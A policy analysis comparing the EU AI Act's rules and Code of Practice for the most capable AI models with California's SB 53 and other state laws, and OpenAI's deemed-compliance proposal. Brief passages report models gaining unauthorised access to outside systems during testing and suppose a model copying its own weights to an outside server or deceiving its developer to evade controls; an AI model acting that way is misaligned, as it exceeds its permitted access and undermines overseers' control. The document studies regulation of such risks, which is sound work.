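# The EU's rules for general-purpose AI in US debates over state frontier AI laws

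## What does the EU require of the developers of the most capable AI models?

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess and reduce large-scale risks from those models and to document how they do it. These duties come up often in the United States, where several states have written their own laws in the absence of a federal one. Americans disagree about whether such a law should make developers follow safety procedures or forbid the harms and leave the procedures to the companies. Supporters of procedural laws cite the EU as proof that developers can operate under such duties, while critics say the EU regulates paperwork instead of harm. OpenAI has proposed that signing the EU's code of practice should count as complying with state law.

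A process-based rule requires a developer to follow, document or disclose safety procedures. For example, the AI Act requires developers to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour and keep a record of the tests. An outcome-based rule forbids a specified harm or an unreasonable risk of it, or makes the developer liable for the harm, whatever procedure the developer followed. An outcome-based rule in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

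### The binding duties

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a working test that counts a model as GPAI if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Laws usually measure a model's size by the number of FLOP used to train it.

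The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* gives every developer of a general-purpose AI model four duties. The developer must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation ready for the authorities, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model and its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model belongs to the upper tier.

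The EU has a separate tier for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The legal criterion is "high impact capabilities". Because these are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 then gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

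The number of models above the threshold is uncertain because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to put the number above 10^25 FLOP at about eighteen in May 2026. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

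For this upper tier, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, "without undue delay"
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

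The duties include both procedures, such as testing and reporting, and results. Developers must "mitigate" risks and secure their models "adequately", and a developer with perfect records could still fail to do either. The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, because its drafters left such details to a code of practice.

The Code of Practice creates no binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. The obligations come from the EU AI Act and apply to developers whether or not they sign the Code. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office helps industry and outside experts draw up codes that cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate. Developers may then "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard appears. Following such a standard would give a developer a formal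 presumption of conformity, which Articles 53 and 55 do not attach to a code. Developers who use neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the Act. The package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not delay the duties on the most capable models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows the 10^25 presumption and the four duties of Article 55 unchanged. Article 56 changed slightly. The Commission now judges a code's adequacy after hearing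 from the board of member-state representatives, whereas the AI Office and that board previously judged it together.

### The Code's safety chapter, in the order a developer would follow it

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which was published on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) matches the Transparency and Copyright chapters to Article 53 of the Act and the Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk.

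The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework that covers all its upper-tier models. The framework sets out when the company will test models during development, what level of risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as models become more capable. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

The framework must also name who inside the company is responsible for what. The European Commission thought this requirement unclear enough to publish a legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories must assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, these are the supervisors, the people who run the risky activity, those who help and check them day to day, and the auditors. Each must have adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

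The developer examines every model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It then works out scenarios for how each harm could happen, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

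One of the most contested points in the drafting was who should run those evaluations. The chapter's final text requires independent outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a developer may do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer cannot find qualified experts. Companies objected that the Act does not require outside evaluation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

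The chapter goes furthest beyond procedure where it has the developer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The developer defines measurable risk tiers for each of the four main risks, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explains where acceptable risk ends. It then compares the model with those tiers, leaving a safety margin. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going on.

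Suppose a company has defined a risk tier for models that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and its tests place a new model in that tier. Publishing the result would satisfy a rule that required only disclosure. Under the Code, the company must also reduce the risk before it releases the model. This condition on release is close to the "unreasonable risk" rule in SB 1047.

The Code still differs from an outcome-based rule in that the developer proposes the standard. Two companies could propose different standards and both follow the Code, provided each can justify its choice to the AI Office. A catastrophe also does not automatically put a signatory in breach. Compliance depends on whether the signatory judged the risk soundly at the time and kept that judgement up to date.

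Developers must mitigate the risks their models pose, through safety measures such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. These measures have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Separate security measures protect the model's weights from theft by outsiders and the company's own staff.

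A developer is to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the evaluation results, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for judging the risk acceptable, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. Developers are to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They are to publish only summaries of the framework and the report, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

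Developers must report serious incidents, and the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. CSIS lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### Who signed, and what enforcement has looked like

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta announced that it would not sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of China's leading developers, are not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency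 and copyright duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to compliance for that part.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles.

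The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the EU authorities. Developers in the upper tier received extra questions about Article 55. Two days later, a Commission spokesman confirmed that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Several news reports placed the requests in September, a date that comes from a further confirmation reported by the news agency AFP and carried in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). That report describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

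Two incidents made the requests more pressing. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into an outside platform during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, also during tests. On 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had raised a recall over specific incidents. By October the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and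 Anthropic Over Agents* (2026).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the Act covers such cases at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which could exclude an unreleased model that breaks out of a test. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model with systemic risk. A narrow reading would leave a large gap, because these accidents happened during tests that the Code requires.

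In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also reports that three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged the EU in an open letter to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter highlights a practical weakness, which is that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU needs the capacity to check. Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, before its full powers took effect. Claims that Europe proves these rules work or fail are therefore based on about four months of enforcement, which has consisted mostly of correspondence.

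### The state bills

American states were writing their own rules over the same period. The first major attempt was SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. Besides banning unreasonable risk, it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on computing cluster operators and auditors. According to CSIS, EU legislators never considered measures that far-reaching. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

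Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and stressed transparency. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators had added a requirement for outside evaluation in July but removed it before the final vote.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Amendments in March 2026 brought its scope into line with SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. The first version of this bill, too, included outside evaluation, but industry opposition led to its removal.

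SB 315, which Illinois approved in 2026, follows the general pattern of the California and New York laws but requires third-party evaluation, which California's SB 53 leaves optional.

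## How closely does California's SB 53 match the EU duties?

SB 53 and the EU Code both require developers to write a framework for managing large-scale risks, follow it, report on each new model and tell the authorities about serious incidents. But SB 53 covers fewer companies and fewer risks, and it does not require a finding that the risks are acceptable before release. It goes further than the Code on publication, regular reports about internal use and, in some respects, protection for employees who raise concerns.

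The table compares SB 53 as enacted with the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The text of SB 53 comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws. An asterisk marks provisions that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
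| Developers covered | Above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumed systemic risk), whatever the revenue |
| Risks | Weapons, unsupervised crime and cyberattacks, loss of control, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the developer identifies |
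| Framework | Publish it and comply with it* | Implement it and give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Release decision | Describe how risk reviews feed into it* | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Report on each model | Public report, including summaries of risk assessments* | Detailed report to the AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but disclose its extent* | Required, with exceptions |
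| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months* | Part of continuous risk assessment, with no separate regular report |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel* | Non-retaliation as an example of good practice, alongside EU whistleblower law |
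| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation* | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |

### Companies and risks

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. This total includes the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

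The EU's training-compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's 10^26. Of the roughly eighteen models above the EU threshold in May 2026, CSIS put only three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above SB 53's.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. Raising the threshold would bring the EU's scope closer to California's. California's definitions may also change. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

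SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" by both the size of the harm and its cause. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form.

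Three of the Code's four main risks roughly match this list, but the fourth, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart in SB 53. A developer whose model could sway large numbers of voters through personalised deception would have to assess that risk under the Code but not under the California law. The Code also sets no minimum number of casualties.

### The framework and the decision to release

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they assess, limit and manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and incident response, but the law does little to specify how well developers must address them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, notes that the bill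 sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty, even if nobody is hurt. The developer can weaken the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

The Code prescribes more of the framework's content than SB 53 does. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", set out risk tiers and safeguards, and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. At least once a year, the developer must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the developer has followed it.

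The biggest difference is in the rules for release. The Code allows a developer to release a model only if the developer finds the risks acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy, and to publish a summary of the results. SB 53 would not prevent the release of a model that could help a novice make a pathogen if the developer's own framework allowed it.

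### Public documents and regulators' documents

SB 53's disclosures are mainly for the public. Developers must publish their framework "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites and publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. They do not have to send the state an unredacted copy, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request one.

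The Code gives the regulator far more information than SB 53 does. The AI Office receives the whole framework, and only national security law can justify redactions in the Model Report. For each relevant evaluation, the developer explains in the report how it ran and scored the test and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these to check whether a reassuring score reflects what the model did.

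Signatories publish only summaries, and only where these help to address systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries, and they need not summarise the Model Report for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

The two regimes are hard to rank on transparency. California lets journalists, researchers and competitors read a company's commitments and track changes to them. But companies need only summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports, so readers may be unable to check the underlying tests. The EU gives officials the material to check those tests, but relies on them having the time and expertise to use it.

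A company subject to both regimes could reuse much of its work. SB 53 allows a transparency report to be part of a longer document, such as a system card, and the Code allows a developer to submit its Model Report through a public link. One public document could therefore serve as both reports if the company were willing to publish the detail that the AI Office requires.

### Outside evaluators and internal use

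SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. Their frameworks must describe their approach to using them, and their transparency reports must summarise how far the evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before the final vote, though it would not have taken effect until 2030, according to the committee analysis.

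The Code requires outside evaluation before release, subject to the exceptions described earlier. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This access includes the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering), where available. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

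SB 53 is more specific than the EU rules about reporting on models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential. Legislators had considered making the assessments public but dropped the idea in the September amendments.

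The Code also applies its risk rules to development and internal use, and the Model Report must explain how the company uses the model to build or oversee other models. But that report is due only when the model goes on the market. If a company kept a powerful model in-house for a year, California could receive several risk summaries before the AI Office received the Model Report.

### Incidents

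The Code and SB 53 define incidents differently, so the same event may be reportable under one but not the other. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt. The Code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Under SB 53, unauthorised copying of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The event could still qualify under SB 53 if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

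That deception category makes SB 53 broader than the Code in one respect. It covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, even if no harm follows. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on harms, infringements or security breaches. Harmless deception might count as a "near miss", which could require the developer to update its Model Report, but would not necessarily trigger a reporting deadline.

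In most other respects, the Code is broader. For example, a signatory that found or reasonably suspected that its model's medical advice had led to a person's death would have to report the death within ten days. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because no one had lost control of the model.

The Code also requires more follow-up. A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Later amendments are optional. California's deadline is shorter only in an emergency, when the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

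### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; the September amendments removed contractors. If a covered employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

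The Code mentions non-retaliation only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture. CSIS points out that the EU's whistleblower directive already provides strict protection and that the Code merely reinforces it. The Code's drafters, however, described current protections as limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

Whistleblowers matter more in California than in the EU because the state has fewer other ways to learn of a violation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that, after legislators removed the audit requirement, catching a company that broke its safety commitments would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

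The penalties also differ widely. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and only from large developers. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation before the bill passed.

### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each release one new model in both California and the EU, and all three have signed the Code.

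Alder trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. It must therefore notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. It needs a framework, a risk assessment, a Model Report, outside evaluators and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53 does not apply to Alder, however large its revenue.

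Birch used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has $200 million in revenue. Its EU duties are the same as Alder's. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report giving its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. It does not need a framework or have to publish any risk assessment. SB 53's civil penalties do not apply to it, although an employee could sue over retaliation.

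Cedar also used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but has $2 billion in revenue. It has the same EU duties as the other two, and all of SB 53's duties apply to it. Beyond what Birch must do, it must publish and follow a framework, summarise its risk assessments, report to the state on internal use and run the anonymous channel. Cedar could owe up to $1 million per violation in California and up to 3 percent of its turnover, or $60 million, in the EU.

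The two regimes therefore look alike from Cedar's position and very different from Alder's.

### Why commentators disagree

According to the committee analysis, SB 53 "draws inspiration from" SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the expert report that Newsom commissioned. The remark comes in a discussion of which companies the bill should cover, just after a passage from the expert report praising the EU's freedom to use criteria other than computing power. SB 53 adopted only a weak version of that freedom, in the form of annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The remark is good evidence that legislators had the EU law in mind, but it doesn't show that they copied its duties.

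The law firm Freshfields finds that SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose AI rules have similar requirements for risk management, documentation and incident reporting. It expects companies that already meet the EU rules to be well placed to comply with SB 53. That is right for a company like Cedar, which would mostly need to publish more and add the California reports. Preparing for SB 53 would help less with the EU rules, since it would not give a company outside evaluators or criteria for acceptable risk.

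CSIS identifies four measures that recur across US and foreign frameworks: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The Code does not require developers to publish the full framework, so publication belongs on that list only if a summary counts. CSIS also describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but the law places lighter duties on companies like Birch too. Still, the two texts fit fairly well with CSIS's overall conclusion that the regimes match in how they govern a model but differ in which models and risks they cover.

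CSIS doubts that Europe simply exported its approach. Many of the same companies, researchers and civil society groups worked on both sets of rules, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI influenced both. Industry practice may be another common source, since according to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

The sharpest dissent comes from Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fine argues that the two laws have little in common beyond the fact that both govern AI. But the piece compares SB 53's risk management and incident reporting with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules require a conformity assessment before sale, which the general-purpose rules do not. Fine is right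 that the Act as a whole covers many more businesses than SB 53 does, but the comparison is little help in judging how similarly the two regimes treat the most capable models.

When it compares incident deadlines, Freshfields also uses the Act's reporting rule for high-risk systems rather than the rules for general-purpose models, as its *EU AI Act unpacked #30* makes clear. It concludes that the timing is similar, at 15 days. But for the most capable models, the Code sets shorter deadlines for deaths, cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure.

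Comparing the wrong provisions can also make the laws look more alike than they are. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together move US regulation towards the EU model. But its detailed evidence compares a draft federal bill with the EU's rules for high-risk products, and it acknowledges that general-purpose AI falls under separate provisions. It also calls the American proposal more onerous because EU manufacturers can declare their own compliance, but the Code normally requires outside evaluators for the most capable models. Illinois has moved closer to the Code than California has by requiring independent audits, although its auditors examine a company's safety practices, while the Code's evaluators test the models themselves.

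## Should signing the EU Code count as complying with state law?

A company that follows the EU Code already does much of what SB 53 requires. In August 2025, OpenAI therefore proposed that California treat companies that had signed the Code as complying with state law. This is a form of deemed compliance, in which a law treats a company as compliant because it meets, or has agreed to meet, another standard. The idea makes sense for duties that the two regimes share, but OpenAI asked California to accept a signature alone. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that let companies meet some state duties by following equivalent federal rules, but these provisions don't cover EU rules.

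### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI proposed the idea to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025 in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), a letter from Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Lehane asked the state to consider developers compliant if they either "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU Code) or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". Lehane had in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it had also committed to working with CAISI, so it stood to qualify either way.

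The letter was obviously aimed at SB 53, though it never names the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had expanded it a month earlier into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Because Lehane wrote about state requirements in general, the proposal could also have covered later California laws.

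Lehane mainly argues that a company that has written a safety framework, assessed its models and set up incident reporting for the EU gains little safety by repeating the work in a different format for California. Other states could then demand their own versions. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) counted 1,000 AI bills moving through state legislatures that year and warned that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

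Lehane also argues that states lack the capacity to test the most capable models, especially where testing requires sensitive information or national security expertise. He says a state that cares about safety should therefore push developers towards the agencies that can do this work. He wants smaller developers exempted from rules that large companies can bear more easily, and warns against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which OpenAI blames for making it much harder to build housing in the state. He adds that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards slowed their US competitors.

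The duplication argument is the strongest of these, since any company subject to both regimes does face overlapping requirements. The others fit the proposal less well. SB 53 doesn't require the state to test models, so California's lack of testing capacity is a poor reason to excuse companies from the law. A start-up that doesn't sell in Europe and has no agreement with CAISI would gain nothing from deemed compliance, so Lehane had to ask for small-firm exemptions separately. The argument about China depends on how much work state law adds. For a company that already follows the Code, SB 53 mostly adds publishing requirements and some reports to the state.

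### Objections and replies

Lehane describes the proposal as "harmonizing" state rules with global standards. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds objects that it is substitution. (The essay's quotations from the letter don't match the published text, but this argument doesn't depend on them.) Governments harmonise their laws by aligning definitions and cutting repeated paperwork while each keeps its own power to enforce. SB 53 does some of this by letting a developer include its transparency report in a longer document written for another purpose. Under substitution, which is what Lehane asked for, a company that satisfies one government has nothing more to prove to the other.

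The most basic objection is that a company can sign the Code without following it. Under Lehane's wording, a company would count as complying with California law from the day it signed, apparently even if it later ignored the Code. OpenAI could reply that the AI Act binds signatories anyway and that the Commission can fine them. But the Commission could not impose those fines until August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect. If California had accepted the proposal, a signatory could have broken its commitments during those months without risking a fine under either law. The state could instead recognise only companies that comply with the Code, but it would need a way to find out which ones do.

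If signing the Code counted as complying with state law, California would struggle to find out whether a developer had broken the Code, because the state has no right to the unredacted documents that the AI Office receives. Its attorney general cannot enforce the AI Act, so California would have no remedy if the Commission overlooked a violation. The best counterargument is that European fines can be far larger than California's and may already give companies enough reason to comply. But the fines work only if the Commission acts, and its priority is harm in Europe. California could keep some control by making a breach of the Code a breach of state law, but its courts would then have to interpret a European document that leaves developers to propose their own standards of acceptable risk.

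Another gap is that the EU duties apply to models on the European market, while Lehane asked California to treat *developers* as compliant. A signatory could release a model in the United States, keep it out of Europe and still count as compliant in California. Large developers have strong commercial reasons to sell in Europe, so they might do this rarely or only for a few months, though the model would be newest and least understood during those months. The same problem affects models that a company uses only internally, since the EU's Model Report is not due until a model goes on the market. California could close most of this gap by granting deemed compliance only for individual models to which the Code applied.

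Californians would also lose access to the full safety frameworks, which the Code doesn't require companies to publish. The state could still require publication and waive the rest. But publication is the core of SB 53, so a company would save much less work than under OpenAI's proposal.

The federal route is weaker than the European one. CAISI agreements are voluntary, and nomadsvagabonds points out that CAISI's focus is national security, that its evaluations need not be public and that California cannot enforce them. Testing also serves a different purpose from SB 53's rules on publication, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The best argument for the federal route is that deemed compliance would give companies a reason to accept expert testing, which SB 53 leaves optional. The agreements would also become less voluntary if a company that left one lost its deemed compliance in California.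 But Lehane asked only that companies "enter into" an agreement, and offered it as an alternative to the Code. A company could therefore choose CAISI and never sign the Code, and the similarity between the Code and California's rules would then be irrelevant.

### SB 3444, the Illinois bill that adopted the idea

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, a bill backed by OpenAI that put Lehane's two routes into legal text and offered protection from liability for following them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) shows that the effect of a deemed-compliance clause depends heavily on its exact wording.

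Under the liability shield in Section 10(a), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

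A developer whose carelessness contributed to 100 deaths could thus escape liability if it had published the right documents and followed its protocol. A company that published nothing would face no penalty under the bill, but it would not be protected from ordinary lawsuits. A developer could also skip both documents for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

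Under Section 10(b), a developer is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)" if it either "agrees to be bound" by the EU's safety and security rules under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or enters into an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's models, facilitate evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, and let the government release information about evaluations of publicly released models. These conditions are more specific than Lehane's phrase "safety-oriented agreement".

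Both routes still require a safety protocol, a condition that the bill's synopsis omits. Section 10(a) requires the developer to have "published" a protocol and followed it, whereas section 10(b) requires only that the developer has "produced" one in a manner "substantially similar" to the Act. A company could argue that a private document is enough under section 10(b). An opponent could answer that publication is part of the manner of producing a protocol under the Act. Section 10(b) doesn't mention the transparency report.

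The phrase "agrees to be bound" also fits the Code poorly, because the Code creates no binding obligations. If a court treated a signature as such an agreement, xAI would probably qualify because it signed the safety chapter, while Meta would need the federal route. Either way, a company can qualify under the bill by agreeing to the requirements, even if it has not met them. Section 25 is stricter about other states' laws, since it excuses only a developer that "is in compliance" with a substantially similar state framework.

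Under Section 10(c), a developer that takes the federal route must certify to the Illinois attorney general that its agreement qualifies. A false certification would violate the Act, although the bill sets no penalty. A developer that takes the EU route doesn't have to file anything. The drafters may have thought a filing unnecessary because the Commission publishes a list of signatories, while a federal agreement might not be public. But neither the list nor the federal certification shows whether a company has a safety protocol.

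The bill also leaves it unclear whether a reckless developer could keep the shield. Section 10(a) contains both the publication requirements and the condition that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Read literally, the bill treats a developer "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)" as having met all of it, including that condition. Elsewhere, the drafters wrote "the requirements of paragraphs (1) and (2)" when they meant only the publication requirements, which supports this reading.

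On the other hand, the word "complying" fits a duty to publish better than a condition about a company's state of mind. A court would also hesitate to find that signing a European code protects a company that deliberately caused mass deaths. The narrower reading is therefore more likely to prevail, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by referring only to paragraphs (1) and (2) in section 10(b).

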